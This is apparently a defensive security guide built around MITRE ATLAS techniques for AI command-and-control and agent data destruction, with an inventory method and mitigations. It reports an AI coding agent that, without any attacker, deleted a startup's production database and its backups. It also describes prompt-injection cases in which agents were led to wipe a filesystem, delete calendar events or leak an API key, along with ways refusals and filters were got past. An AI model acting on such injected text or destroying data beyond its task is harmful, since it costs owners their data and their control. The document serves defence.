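AML.T0114 is based on *AI in the Middle*, which the security company Check Point's research team published on 17 February 2026. MITRE records it as an exercise, AML.CS0061. As with SesameOp, an attacker must first get malware onto the machine by some other means.

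The researchers looked for AI assistants that anyone could use without logging in and that would open a web page chosen by the user and report its contents. xAI's Grok and Microsoft Copilot both qualified. The researchers' test malware collected basic information about the computer and added it to the address of a page on their own website. It then opened the assistant's chat page in a hidden browser window and asked for a summary of the page at that address. When the assistant opened the page, the information reached the researchers' server. The page contained a command, which the assistant repeated in its answer. The malware extracted the command and ran it, which in this test only opened the Windows calculator.

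The malware used a browser component that comes with Windows 11, so the attacker might not have to install one. The researchers chose it because requests that don't look like a normal browser session are more likely to hit usage limits or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated programs.

The two services would not send data to a bare IP address or an unencrypted site, so the researchers registered a domain and built an innocent-looking website about Siamese cats. Some services also tried to block or remove data that looked sensitive, but the researchers disguised the data to get past this.

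Unlike in SesameOp, a model takes part here, because the assistant has to read the request and the page. But the assistant belongs to the provider and has no access to the victim's computer. Its user is the malware, and it does what the malware asks. To the assistant, the exchange can look much like an ordinary request to summarise a page.

OpenAI could shut down SesameOp's channel by disabling a key and an account. The web version has no key and, when used anonymously, no account to suspend. The provider could refuse to open the attacker's website, but the attacker could register another. To stop the method more generally, the provider has to change the service, for instance by requiring a login before the assistant opens web pages.

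Check Point Research recommends such a requirement. Malware on an employee's computer might still be able to use a session in which the employee has already logged in, but the provider would then have an account to suspend and a history to search.

They also want providers to show companies which addresses an assistant opens on their behalf, because the provider makes the connection to the attacker's website and the victim's own network records show only a visit to the AI service. The researchers recommend that companies treat AI services as sensitive destinations for outgoing traffic and watch for automated use.

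### What the providers changed

Check Point's *Using AI for Covert Command and Control Channels* reports that Microsoft confirmed the findings and changed how Copilot fetches web pages. Intelligibberish's *Researchers Turn Copilot and Grok Into Secret Malware Command Channels* (2026), a less established source, reports that Microsoft gave no details of the change and that xAI had not commented publicly by 20 February. Without more information, the safest assumption is that either service could still act as a relay.

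Check Point had not seen criminals use the technique when it published the research. The method worked on two services in its test, but the test doesn't show how long a real attack would go unnoticed. Check Point also sells a product that inspects AI traffic, which gives it a commercial reason to stress the danger. Even so, the lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because the method is simple and few companies could recognise an attack in their records.

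### Malware that gets its commands from a model

In both techniques, the attacker writes the commands and the AI service passes them on. Malware can also have a model write the commands, which MITRE lists separately as Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102).

The known example is LAMEHUG, which Ukrainian authorities reported in July 2025 and attributed to APT28, a Russian state-backed group. The attackers sent it to Ukraine's security and defence sector from a compromised government email account. The malware sent requests in ordinary language to a model hosted on Hugging Face and ran the commands the model returned. It was set up to collect files and send them to the attackers.

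The commands can differ each time, so a scanner that looks for a fixed command may miss them. But the requests are in plain language, so a provider that read them might be able to tell what the malware was for. OpenAI could not have done this with SesameOp, because its messages were encrypted.

Check Point Research expects later malware to send a model a description of the infected machine and let the model choose the next step, but concedes that today's examples are largely experimental and do little that conventional malware couldn't. A chat page that relays commands could also carry these exchanges, so one piece of malware might eventually combine both techniques.

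### Working out which one it is

Investigators should first identify the program that opened the connection. If it was the agent, they should read its prompts and tool calls and check its instruction files for changes. If it was a hidden browser window or a program with no reason to use AI, malware is more likely. A familiar program name doesn't rule out malware, since SesameOp ran inside a legitimate utility, so investigators should also check which libraries the program loaded.

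The API key, if there is one, is the next thing to check. If the key belongs to the company, someone may have stolen it, and the company can revoke it without waiting for the provider. If the key is unfamiliar, only the provider can trace it to an account and disable it.

Finding one kind of compromise doesn't rule out the other. A hijacked agent can install malware, and malware can edit an agent's instruction files if it has permission to write to them. An investigator who finds either should check for the other before declaring the machine clean.

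The table compares the three command-and-control techniques. The entries for AML.T0096 are based on SesameOp, and those for AML.T0114 on Check Point Research's test.

| | AI Agent (AML.T0108) | AI Service API (AML.T0096) | AI Service Web Interface (AML.T0114) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker has compromised | The victim's agent | The victim's machine, using malware | The victim's machine, using malware |
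| Who interprets the commands | The agent's model, which turns them into tool calls | The malware; the provider only stores them | The malware; the provider's assistant fetches and repeats them |
| Whose account the attacker uses | The agent's own accounts and permissions | The account linked to the key in the malware | None, if the service allows anonymous use |
| Which record shows it | Logs of prompts and tool calls; changes to instruction files or memory | Records of which program contacted the AI service; the provider's API logs | Records of hidden or automated browser use; the provider's logs of prompts and fetched pages |
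| Who can cut it off | The owner, by stopping the agent and removing the planted instructions | The provider, by disabling the key and account; the victim, by removing the malware | The provider, by restricting anonymous web fetching; the victim, by blocking the service or removing the malware |

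## Finding which agent tools could destroy data

An attacker can use Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) on specific systems or across an entire network. The definition in MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026) covers any agent tool that can perform mutative operations.

MITRE doesn't list the agent tools that could destroy data, so each organisation has to make its own list. In August 2026, MITRE's D3FEND page for the technique, *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, also had no links to files, processes or network traffic. The known cases are a good place to start, because in several of them the dangerous permission was somewhere the owner might not have looked.

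### The Amazon Q incident

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers its coding assistant Amazon Q Developer as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the extension's build settings contained a GitHub token with overly broad permissions. On 13 July 2025 an attacker used the token to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository. The release process automatically included the commit in version 1.84.0, which was released on 17 July.

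The attacker intended the code to start a new Amazon Q agent on the computer of anyone who installed the update. The launch options approved every tool in advance and turned off all questions to the user. According to MITRE's record, the attacker instructed the agent to delete the user's files, then look for AWS credentials on the machine and use them to delete virtual machines, stored data and user accounts in the cloud. The attacker also told it to keep working until it had finished and to log what it deleted.

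AWS says none of this happened. Its security team inspected the code and concluded that a syntax error had stopped it from running, so it changed nothing in any customer's environment. According to the public record of the flaw, reproduced in *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the code does run when the editor loads the extension, but the error prevents it from calling the program that would start the agent. In both accounts, no agent started. AWS has an interest in this conclusion, but MITRE links to the public commit, so outsiders can check at least part of the code.

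AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. By MITRE's timeline, Amazon identified the problem on 23 July and had withdrawn version 1.84.0 by 25 July, so the malicious version was available for at least six days. Withdrawing 1.84.0 did not remove it from machines that already had it. AWS told customers to stop using that version and any copies other developers had built from it, and published a file hash that companies can use to search for it.

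The severity score is a poor guide to what the attacker was trying to do. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-8217*, an entry from Croatia's national computer emergency team, gives the flaw 4.0 out of 10 and rates its effect on availability as none. Those ratings are fair because the code could not work as intended, but a security team that ranks problems by score alone would give low priority to an attempt to wipe customers' computers and cloud accounts.

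### What the "Realized" label records

The *Realized* label on AML.T0101 appears to rest on the Amazon Q incident. PromptRiskDB's *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, a May 2026 copy of the entry, already has the label and lists only two case studies, Amazon Q and an exercise by researchers. So *Realized* here means that an attacker tried the technique on real users, whether or not anyone lost data.

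MITRE's record of the incident could mislead readers about whether anything was deleted. In the summary, MITRE reports that the code failed, but in the list of attack steps it says the agent deleted files and cloud resources. Anyone who copies only the steps into a threat model will record a loss that AWS says never occurred.

The attacker planned to launch a new agent rather than hijack one that a victim was already using, which is why MITRE also files the case under Deploy AI Agent. No public report appears to confirm that a criminal has turned a company's own working agent against its data.

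It is hard to know what would have happened without the syntax error. The model might have refused the instructions, and it could have reached the cloud only from machines with usable AWS credentials. Still, the attacker got destructive instructions into an official release, and the syntax error is the only obstacle to them that AWS's bulletin mentions.

### Destructive actions in researchers' tests

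The exercise in the May copy dates from October 2024. *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) describes a test Martin ran for HiddenLayer on Claude Computer Use, which Anthropic had just released. The agent could run shell commands as well as use the mouse and keyboard. Martin hid an instruction in a PDF and asked the agent to open the file and follow its set-up steps.

The first version of the PDF contained a plain command to delete every file on the system. Claude recognised the danger and stopped. Martin then encoded the command and added a claim that the machine was a test environment where dangerous commands were acceptable. Claude decoded the command and ran it, deleting the whole filesystem.

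Martin shows one successful run and gives no success rate. His set-up runs in a container, an isolated environment on the host computer, so the deletion probably destroyed nothing outside it. The day before Martin's post, Anthropic had advised using a dedicated virtual machine, limiting access to sensitive data and keeping a human involved (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anthropic had also trained its models to resist injected instructions, but Martin got past that training with a second draft.

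The result is now two years old, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model would fail in this way. Neither HiddenLayer nor Anthropic appears to have published a repeat of the test on a 2026 model.

In July 2026 MITRE added another exercise that it links to AML.T0101, though the attack dates from August 2025. Researchers at the security company SafeBreach sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. Gemini, Google's assistant, read the title when the victim asked about upcoming events. It deleted an event from the victim's calendar only later, when the victim replied with something like "Thanks". The delay got around restrictions that applied while Gemini was handling the retrieved content.

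Losing one calendar event is a minor harm, but the attack needed no shell or stolen password. Gemini used access that the victim had given it, so its request to the calendar service presumably looked normal. The same kind of invitation also made Gemini operate the victim's connected windows, boiler and lights.

A more recent test is relevant to an inventory of agent tools, although it deleted nothing. Microsoft's Defender researchers tested the Claude Code GitHub Action, an agent that runs inside GitHub's automation and reads issues and comments. Injected text made the agent use its file-reading tool to obtain the API key it was running with. Anthropic had sandboxed shell commands, but the file reader ran outside the sandbox. Microsoft reported the problem on 29 April 2026, and on 5 May Anthropic blocked the tool from reading the sensitive system files involved.

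The test shows that injected text could still control a widely available agent in 2026. It also shows that a read-only tool can lead to deletion, because an attacker who uses it to steal a cloud credential can then delete the data from outside. The agent's tool log would record the file read but not the deletion.

### How much an agent can delete by accident

In April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally wiped the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The accident falls outside AML.T0101 because there was no attacker, but it gives a better idea of what existing permissions allow.

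According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*, founder Jer Crane said the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. The agent used a token it had found, which PocketOS had not realised could be used to delete the volume.

The agent's error began in staging, the environment for testing changes, but the agent also had access to production. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports Crane's explanation that Railway's tokens had broad permissions across environments and that its interface let a single call delete a volume and its backups without confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data.

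Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The deleted records covered several months and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, were essential to both PocketOS and its customers. PocketOS began rebuilding what it could by hand. The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered, but the company could not have counted on that when it lost the volume.

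The Verge also warns that part of the story comes from the chatbot's own explanation, which may be wrong. Most of the rest comes from Crane, who had reason to blame his suppliers. He put more weight on the token and Railway's interface than on the model's decision, and a defender should probably do the same, because an attacker who hijacked that agent could have made the same call with the same token.

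### Building the inventory

The list should start from the tool descriptions that the agent's program gives the model, including those for MCP servers and installed skills. Asking the agent what it can do is quicker but less reliable, because the model may omit a tool, and a compromised agent may do so on the attacker's instructions.

For each tool, the owner should find out which account it uses, what that account may change or delete, and what arguments the tool accepts. A tool that accepts any database query can do everything its account can, while one that can only update one field in a customer record is fairly safe even under a powerful database account.

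The next step is to look for credentials that the agent could find for itself in configuration files, environment variables, saved cloud profiles and code repositories. An inventory of tools alone would have missed two such credentials: the PocketOS token and the AWS credentials that the Amazon Q attacker hoped to use.

The table lists the main things to check. The worst case assumes that the agent's account has full rights over the item, but the owner may find that the account has fewer.

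| What the agent can change | Worst case from one call | What recovery depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Loss of everything the account can write to, including network drives and synchronised folders | A copy on another system, since deletion from a shell usually bypasses the recycle bin |
| Databases | Loss of a whole database | A backup from before the deletion, and a log of later changes |
| Cloud resources | Loss of a storage volume or a whole project | The provider's grace period, if it has one, or a copy under another account |
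| User accounts | A person or service loses access, and the provider may delete the account's data too | Whether the provider can restore the old account, because a new one may lack its permissions and keys |
| Code repositories | Loss of the code, its history and its issues | A full copy elsewhere, which may not include the issues or settings |
| Email, calendars and shared documents | Loss of a folder or a whole mailbox | How long the service keeps deleted items, and whether the agent can empty the bin |
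| Backups | Loss of every restore point | Another copy that the agent's credentials can't reach |

A change to a repository may cause harm beyond it. In the Amazon Q incident, the token allowed a single commit, but the automatic release process distributed that commit to users. If a repository feeds a release or deployment system, the inventory should also list what that system can change.

### Tools that delete indirectly

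The hardest tools to classify have no delete function but can still delete data. The most important is a general shell, which can delete anything its account can. The inventory should list shells and code interpreters under every row of the table that their accounts can reach.

An agent that controls a screen may be able to run shell commands if it can open a terminal. MITRE records a May 2025 exercise in which a website posed as a check for computer users. An agent running Claude Computer Use clicked a button that copied a command, then opened a terminal, pasted the command and ran it. The command only opened the calculator.

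Lists of "safe" shell commands need checking too. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) acknowledges that the company's assistants could run commands such as find, grep and echo without human confirmation. Besides searching for files, find can delete them, and a shell can use the output of echo to replace a file's contents. The problem AWS described required an open chat session and a malicious file, and the company did not report any deletion. Even so, anyone who approves commands by name should check every option those commands accept.

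A tool can also do more than its designer intended. Microsoft's researchers found a flaw in the search tool of Semantic Kernel, the company's framework for building agents. The tool ran part of the search request as code, so an injected prompt could use it to run programs on the host machine. Microsoft has fixed the flaw, but an inventory made before then would probably have listed the tool as read-only. Tools that turn the model's text into code or database queries therefore deserve closer review.

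Some files can cause commands to run later. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in software behind the Amazon Q plugins. If a user opened a malicious project and chose to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. An agent that can edit such files may be able to delete data without calling a shell tool.

An editing tool can destroy data wherever the service doesn't keep earlier versions, because saving an empty document over a full one erases the contents. Small changes can be worse than a complete wipe, since they may go unnoticed until the backups also contain the altered data. MITRE warns in its description of the Impact tactic that business processes can look fine after an attacker has changed them.

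Many services automatically delete old files, logs or backups after a set retention period. An agent that can shorten this period can make the service delete the data. The agent's log would show a settings change, and the deletion might follow hours later under the service's own account. Turning off version history also deletes nothing at first, but it makes the next overwrite permanent.

If an agent deletes the only key to encrypted data, the files remain but nobody can read them. A key should therefore rank as high in an inventory as all the data it protects.

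### Ranking what the agent can destroy

Once the list is complete, the owner can rank the operations by how much one call can remove and whether anyone can undo it. To judge how much a call can remove, the owner should consider the largest call the tool accepts. A tool normally used to delete one file may also accept a folder, a list or a wildcard that matches thousands of files. Deleting a parent item, such as a cloud project, may remove everything inside it.

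For the second, the owner needs to know who can restore the data, from where and how quickly. It is best to try the restore on a test copy, because an untested backup may be incomplete. A recovery method shouldn't count if the same credential can destroy it. PocketOS had backups, but the call that deleted its data deleted them too.

Operations that remove a lot of data and can't be undone should rank highest, such as deleting a storage volume along with its backups. Shortening the retention period for all backups also belongs in this group, although it may look like routine administration. Deleting a single calendar event would normally rank near the bottom, provided the calendar keeps deleted events for a while.

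The middle of the list is harder to order because it includes both small permanent deletions and large ones that the owner can reverse. An agent can repeat a small deletion thousands of times. Calls can add up quickly, as they did with Mandiant's accounting agent, and the Amazon Q attacker told the agent to keep working until it had finished. Unless the service limits the number of calls, small permanent deletions should therefore rank close to large permanent ones.

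Even when a large deletion is reversible, a business may be unable to operate while it restores the data. Recording the recovery time in hours makes this disruption easier to judge. A company that can't tolerate a day's outage should rank these operations higher than one that can.

The inventory should also record which operations need confirmation and which system enforces it. The Amazon Q attacker launched the agent with options that turned off its confirmation prompts, so a check in the agent's own program shouldn't lower an operation's rank. Confirmation is stronger when the database or cloud provider enforces it, as long as the agent can't supply it.

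An inventory can go out of date without anyone adding a tool. MITRE records a real case in which a package posed as the official MCP server of the email company Postmark. It worked normally until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then an update made it secretly copy an attacker on the emails it sent. An update could add a deletion function just as easily. The owner should review a tool's entry whenever the tool changes or its account gains new permissions.

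## Choosing mitigations: what ATLAS assigns and what it leaves out

Defenders can look for controls in ATLAS. For each mitigation, MITRE lists the techniques it works against and gives a short reason for each link. The July 2026 file has nine links for data destruction and the three command-and-control techniques. The table shortens the names and reasons.

| Technique | Mitigation | MITRE's reason |
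|---|---|---|
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0101) | Telemetry logging (AML.M0024) | Logs of tool calls help detect malicious ones |
| AML.T0101 | Permissions for privileged agents (AML.M0026) | Access controls limit how far an attacker can abuse a compromised agent's tools |
| AML.T0101 | Permissions inherited from the user (AML.M0027) | An agent that inherits its user's permissions gives an attacker less scope to abuse its tools |
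| AML.T0101 | Tool permissions (AML.M0028) | Tools that inherit the access limits of the user or agent calling them make it harder to destroy data |
| AML.T0101 | Human confirmation (AML.M0029) | A confirmation step can stop an attacker from running tools automatically |
| AML.T0101 | Restrictions when untrusted data is present (AML.M0030) | Limits on automatic tool use can stop injected text from triggering tools |
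| AI Agent (AML.T0108) | Guardrails (AML.M0020) | Guardrails block malicious instructions, command outputs and unsafe tool requests |
| AI Service API (AML.T0096) | Access control for AI in production (AML.M0019) | The service should authenticate callers and monitor queries for misuse |
| AI Service Web Interface (AML.T0114) | Telemetry logging (AML.M0024) | Logs can help detect suspicious prompts, browser use, page requests and answers that relay commands |

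A May 2026 third-party copy of the data destruction entry also listed six mitigations. A copy of MITRE's AI Agent entry from the same month listed none, so the guardrails link appears to be new.

The links include no measure of how well a control works or what it costs, and most of the reasons given are only that the control "can" help. A defender can use the links to find candidate controls but has to decide separately which to adopt first.

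### Where the assigned mitigation falls short

Guardrails are filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. To stop an agent from serving as a command channel, they have to detect the attacker's text. That is hard when the text resembles a normal request, as Rehberger's instruction to take a screenshot of an inbox did. A company that installed only guardrails would have no other protection when the filter missed an instruction.

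Victims have little control over the mitigation for AI Service API. SesameOp's operators had a valid key, so they would have passed authentication, and only OpenAI could monitor what they did. When attackers use a public chat page, the provider also holds most of the useful logs. For both techniques, victims also need malware detection and rules on which programs may contact AI services, but MITRE doesn't link either measure to these techniques.

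### What a missing link means

The July file lists no mitigations for Deploy AI Agent or AI Agent Tool Poisoning, although MITRE rates both as *Realized*. An empty entry means only that MITRE has recorded no mitigation. For example, guardrails were no less effective in May, before MITRE linked them to AI Agent, than they were in July.

Another example is Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application, which had no mitigations in PromptRiskDB's copy and still had none in July. PromptRiskDB illustrates it with a June 2025 exercise in which researchers from Cato Networks hid instructions in support tickets. An agent later processed the tickets with the same access as internal staff. The tickets do no harm until the agent follows the instructions, though, and MITRE lists several mitigations for that step, prompt injection.

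Some gaps look accidental. MITRE links segmentation, which separates the parts of an agent system, and input and output validation to stealing data through an agent's tools, but not to destroying data through them. An agent that can't reach the production database can't copy or delete it, so MITRE probably just hasn't added the missing links yet.

MITRE's own documents also differ. Its OpenClaw investigation lists six mitigations for context poisoning, including memory hardening and logging. The July file links only two, memory hardening and red-team exercises. Altered configuration, which had no mitigations, is now linked to red-team exercises. An exercise doesn't block an attack, but in explaining the link, MITRE says the company should afterwards improve access controls, approval of changes, integrity monitoring and restoration from trusted configurations.

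### Filling the gap from earlier steps

An attacker must gain control of an agent before using it as a command channel. In HiddenLayer's exercise, the agent read an injected instruction, called its shell tool and changed a configuration file before it began fetching commands. Stopping any of those steps would have prevented the channel, so mitigations for them are also candidates for the AI Agent technique.

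A defender can find mitigations by looking up four techniques: prompt injection (AML.T0051), tool invocation (AML.T0053), context poisoning (AML.T0080) and configuration change (AML.T0081). Together they have 14 mitigations in the July file, compared with one for AI Agent itself. Checking the main entry for prompt injection as well as the sub-technique for indirect injection is important because the sub-technique has only three mitigations (logging, validation and red-team exercises), while the main entry has seven.

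The next table applies the same method to data destruction. "ATLAS" means MITRE links the mitigation to that technique, and "inferred" means MITRE links it only to an earlier step. "Added" marks controls drawn from the cases described so far that MITRE doesn't link to either the technique or an earlier step.

| Mitigation | Earlier steps MITRE links it to | Command channel (AML.T0108) | Data destruction (AML.T0101) |
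|---|---|---|---|
| Access control for AI in production (M0019) | Injection | Inferred | Inferred |
| Guardrails (M0020) | Injection, tool invocation | ATLAS | Inferred |
| Guidelines telling the model what to refuse (M0021) | Injection, tool invocation | Inferred | Inferred |
| Model alignment, such as safety training (M0022) | Injection, tool invocation | Inferred | Inferred |
| Telemetry logging (M0024) | Injection, tool invocation | Inferred | ATLAS |
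| Permissions for privileged agents (M0026) | Tool invocation | Inferred | ATLAS |
| Permissions inherited from the user (M0027) | Tool invocation | Inferred | ATLAS |
| Tool permissions (M0028) | Tool invocation | Inferred | ATLAS |
| Human confirmation (M0029) | Tool invocation | Inferred | ATLAS |
| Restrictions when untrusted data is present (M0030) | Tool invocation | Inferred | ATLAS |
| Memory hardening (M0031) | Context poisoning | Inferred | Inferred |
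| Segmentation (M0032) | Tool invocation | Inferred | Inferred |
| Input and output validation (M0033) | Injection, tool invocation | Inferred | Inferred |
| Red-team exercises (M0035) | All four | Inferred | Inferred |
| Limits on tool calls and running time (M0036) | None | – | Added |
| Egress control | None | Added | – |
| Read-only instruction files | None | Added | – |
| Backups the agent can't reach | None | – | Added |

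MITRE lists limits on tool calls as a mitigation for attacks that run up an agent's costs. The table includes these limits because they would also slow an agent that deletes thousands of items one at a time.

An inferred mitigation helps only if the attack includes the step it addresses. Memory hardening would not have stopped Reprompt, which made no lasting change to memory. Access control for the model does little against indirect injection, because the agent itself fetches the attacker's text. An attacker who reaches an exposed OpenClaw control interface can command the agent without prompt injection, so defenses against injection would not stop that attack.

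The method can also produce misleading answers for Deploy AI Agent. ATLAS lists human confirmation as a mitigation for tool invocation, but an attacker who launches their own agent can turn confirmation off, as the Amazon Q attacker tried to do. Limits on which programs can start and on the credentials stored on the machine would be more useful.

For tool poisoning, the closest guidance is in the entry for agent tools that arrive through the supply chain (AML.T0010.005). MITRE suggests introducing a harmless but untrusted tool to test whether the company's reviews, integrity checks and permission limits work.

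### What D3FEND and ATT&CK add

D3FEND can't yet fill these gaps. It matches attacks with defences by the files, processes and network traffic involved, and its pages for AML.T0108 and AML.T0101 still listed none of these in August 2026. Defenders may do better to start from the ordinary events an agent causes, such as a new process, a changed file or an outgoing connection.

ATT&CK may now cover part of the problem. Its version 19 text, as published by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, already mentioned the use of invisible characters to hide prompt injections in emails and documents. Version 20 has nine additions, including AI prompt injection, according to Rees's study guide, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*.

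A prompt injection technique would cover a common first step in both attacks. But neither MITRE's release summary nor Rees's notice mentions an agent used for command and control or an agent whose tools destroy data, so a match for AML.T0108 or AML.T0101 is unconfirmed. The new command-and-control techniques in the summary are for industrial control systems. The July ATLAS file is older than version 20, so it can't show whether a match exists. Until MITRE publishes a mapping, a security team should keep the ATLAS number on its alerts even if it also assigns an ATT&CK number.

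### Choosing controls for a coding agent

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to fix problems people report in its public GitHub repository. The agent runs shell commands on a build machine, pushes changes to the repository and manages a test environment in the cloud. Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue, so strangers' text regularly enters the agent's context.

The inventory shows three main dangers:

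- **Cloud:** The agent's account can delete production storage and its backups, because someone copied its permissions from an engineer's account. This ranks highest.
- **Repository:** The agent can push to the main branch, and the company automatically deploys every change there. A bad change could therefore damage the live service.
- **Shell:** The company could rebuild the build machine in an hour, so losing its files would be a minor problem. But the shell can also read a cloud key stored there, which makes this access almost as dangerous as the cloud account.

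The company should turn on logging of tool calls (M0024) straight away. Logging is usually cheap, and after a few weeks the company can see which permissions the agent uses and remove the others with less risk of breaking something. It should remove the right to delete production data without waiting for those logs, because a test agent doesn't need it.

To order the remaining controls, the company can ask whether each would still work if the model did everything an attacker asked. Controls that pass this test should generally come first, starting with those that protect against the worst loss:

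1. Remove the agent's rights to production storage, backups and backup settings (M0026 and M0028).
2. Keep a backup under an account that the agent's credentials can't reach (added).
3. Remove stored keys from the build machine, and separate the agent from systems that hold secrets (M0032).
4. Require a person to approve each change to the main branch, and have the repository service enforce this (M0029).
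5. Allow outgoing connections only to addresses the agent needs (added).
6. Make the agent's instruction files and approval settings read-only (added).
7. Require approval for shell, repository and cloud actions after the agent has read a stranger's text (M0030).
8. Filter incoming text and check the arguments of tool calls (M0020 and M0033).

The list omits permissions inherited from the user (M0027) because this agent has no obvious user. A separate account with few rights is a better choice here. If the agent inherited the permissions of whoever opened the issue, it usually couldn't change the repository, and if it inherited an engineer's, it would regain the access that caused the problem.

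Requiring approval for an agent's actions after it reads a stranger's text comes late in the order because it would interrupt almost every task, and people who approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. The company could begin by requiring approval for cloud actions, which should be rarer than shell commands.

Filters come last because they depend on recognising what the attacker wrote. MITRE's record of Microsoft's test on the Claude Code GitHub Action shows how they can fail. The injected text got past the model's refusal to reveal a key by presenting the request as a compliance review. The agent also left off the first few characters of the key, so GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets did not recognise it.

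The same record shows why removing stored keys ranks above egress control. The researchers identified four ways to get a key out: the agent's web tool, its shell, its GitHub connection and the logs of the automated job. A list of approved addresses might block the first two, but the agent needs GitHub for its work. Removing stored keys from the machine prevents them from leaving by any of the four routes.

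Finally, the company should test the controls (M0035). MITRE suggests trying to use unauthorised tools, pass unsafe arguments, exceed the user's privileges and combine tools in harmful ways. The tester should also make some of these calls without the model, using the agent's credentials on a copy of the environment. If the model refuses to delete a storage volume, the company still doesn't know whether the cloud account would have allowed the deletion.

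## Limiting what an agent can reach, install and delete

A deceived model can only use what its owner has connected to it. Limits on accounts, networks, packages and storage are enforced outside the model, so they still hold when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

The most detailed official advice on these limits is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), one of those agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. Coding agents that push changes to a live service already exceed those limits. The guide doesn't measure how much each practice helps, so deciding which to adopt first is a matter of judgement.

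It makes sense to restrict the agent's permissions first, because a permission it lacks needs no further protection. The next steps, in order, are to isolate the agent, control what it installs, and set up storage that can undo any damage the earlier steps don't prevent. If the agent can currently delete a backup, though, the owner should put a copy out of its reach on the first day.

NIST, the US standards agency, offers less so far. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* will adapt its standard catalogue of security controls to AI, but in October 2026 the versions for single agents and groups of agents were still proposals. NIST renamed the project that month from "Securing AI Systems", the name used in older material. A draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, covers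 agent identity. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), which is scheduled for 10 November and covers NIST's next steps.

### Whose permissions the agent uses

MITRE has separate mitigations for privileged agents, agents that act for one user, and tools that several agents share.

A privileged agent (AML.M0026) has more rights than an ordinary user or serves several users. No single person's permissions limit what it can do, so the owner has to set the limits, usually through a role that lists the permitted actions. The main danger is that someone with few rights can ask the agent to do what they couldn't do themselves. In one of ASD's scenarios, an agent that installs patches can write to files across the company's devices. A malicious insider outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and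 clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The service should therefore check the rights of the person asking as well as the agent's.

An agent that acts for one user (AML.M0027) should use access delegated by that user and have no permission the user lacks. This is only an upper limit, since an assistant that sorts an administrator's email doesn't need her right to delete accounts. MITRE also advises decommissioning the agent when it is no longer needed, which should include revoking its login.

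A dozen agents may share one tool, such as a database connector. If the connector uses its own powerful account, every agent that calls it can do whatever that account can, even things the agent's own role forbids. MITRE recommends that the tool take on the identity and restrictions of the agent calling it (AML.M0028). The owner can usually set this in the MCP server, or in more complex cases in the tool's own configuration. One way to check is to call the tool from a test agent with no rights and see whether it still returns data.

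ASD recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic identity, keeping a registry of agents and refusing any that aren't in it. This makes it harder for an attacker to launch their own agent, though they could still steal a registered agent's keys.

### Short-lived credentials and separate delete rights

ASD advises replacing permanent secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete. If the API keys that HiddenLayer's researchers took from OpenClaw had expired after an hour, they would have been of little use the next day.

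Giving a credential an expiry time doesn't stop an attacker who controls the agent before the credential expires, or who can make the agent request a new one. The system that issues credentials should therefore tie each one to a job that the agent didn't start, such as a scheduled run or an employee's request.

Permission checks that run only at start-up are another weakness. ASD warns that an attacker can keep using an old "allow" decision, and recommends checking every request. Some access tokens cause a similar problem because services accept them until they expire without rechecking with the issuer. An attacker who has such a token may be able to use it until it expires, even after the owner has disabled the account.

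Reading and deleting should be done from different accounts. ASD suggests roles such as Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator, with clear boundaries between them and delegated rights that expire. In a simple version, the reader can search and summarise but change nothing, and only the actuator can write. Injected text can still cause harm, because the actuator acts on what the reader passes to it. Many agents don't need the right to delete. They can move items to an archive folder, which a scheduled job under another account can empty later. ASD also says agents must not be able to change their own privileges, since they could then restore any the owner had removed.

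An Australian rule for human administrators is a good model for agents. ASD's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* (2025) bars privileged accounts from accessing the internet, email and web services unless someone has explicitly authorised the access, and strictly limits the exceptions. Under a similar rule, an agent account that can delete production data couldn't also browse the web or read incoming mail, where strangers can leave instructions.

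### Sandboxes that start clean

Roles in outside services don't protect the machine the agent runs on. To protect it, MITRE recommends segmentation (AML.M0032), which includes containers, sandboxes for running code, and limits on network access and tool calls. MITRE also recommends building the container or virtual machine from a clean base image before each run.

A rebuild removes what an attacker left on the disk, such as an edited instruction file, a scheduled task or ordinary malware. It would have removed the lines that HiddenLayer's researchers added to HEARTBEAT.md if the file came from the image, but not if it was in a folder that carries over between runs. Most agents need such a folder to save their work. Memory in a cloud service also survives a rebuild, as does a poisoned repository that the agent downloads again each morning. The owner should list everything that carries over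 and monitor those places for changes.

Inside the sandbox, the agent should have access to its project folder and little else. The agent's instruction files and approval settings should be read-only. The user's home folder should stay outside the sandbox, because it often holds cloud credentials, login keys and browser sessions. A program that can access the socket controlling the container software can bypass the isolation by starting a new container with the host's whole disk attached.

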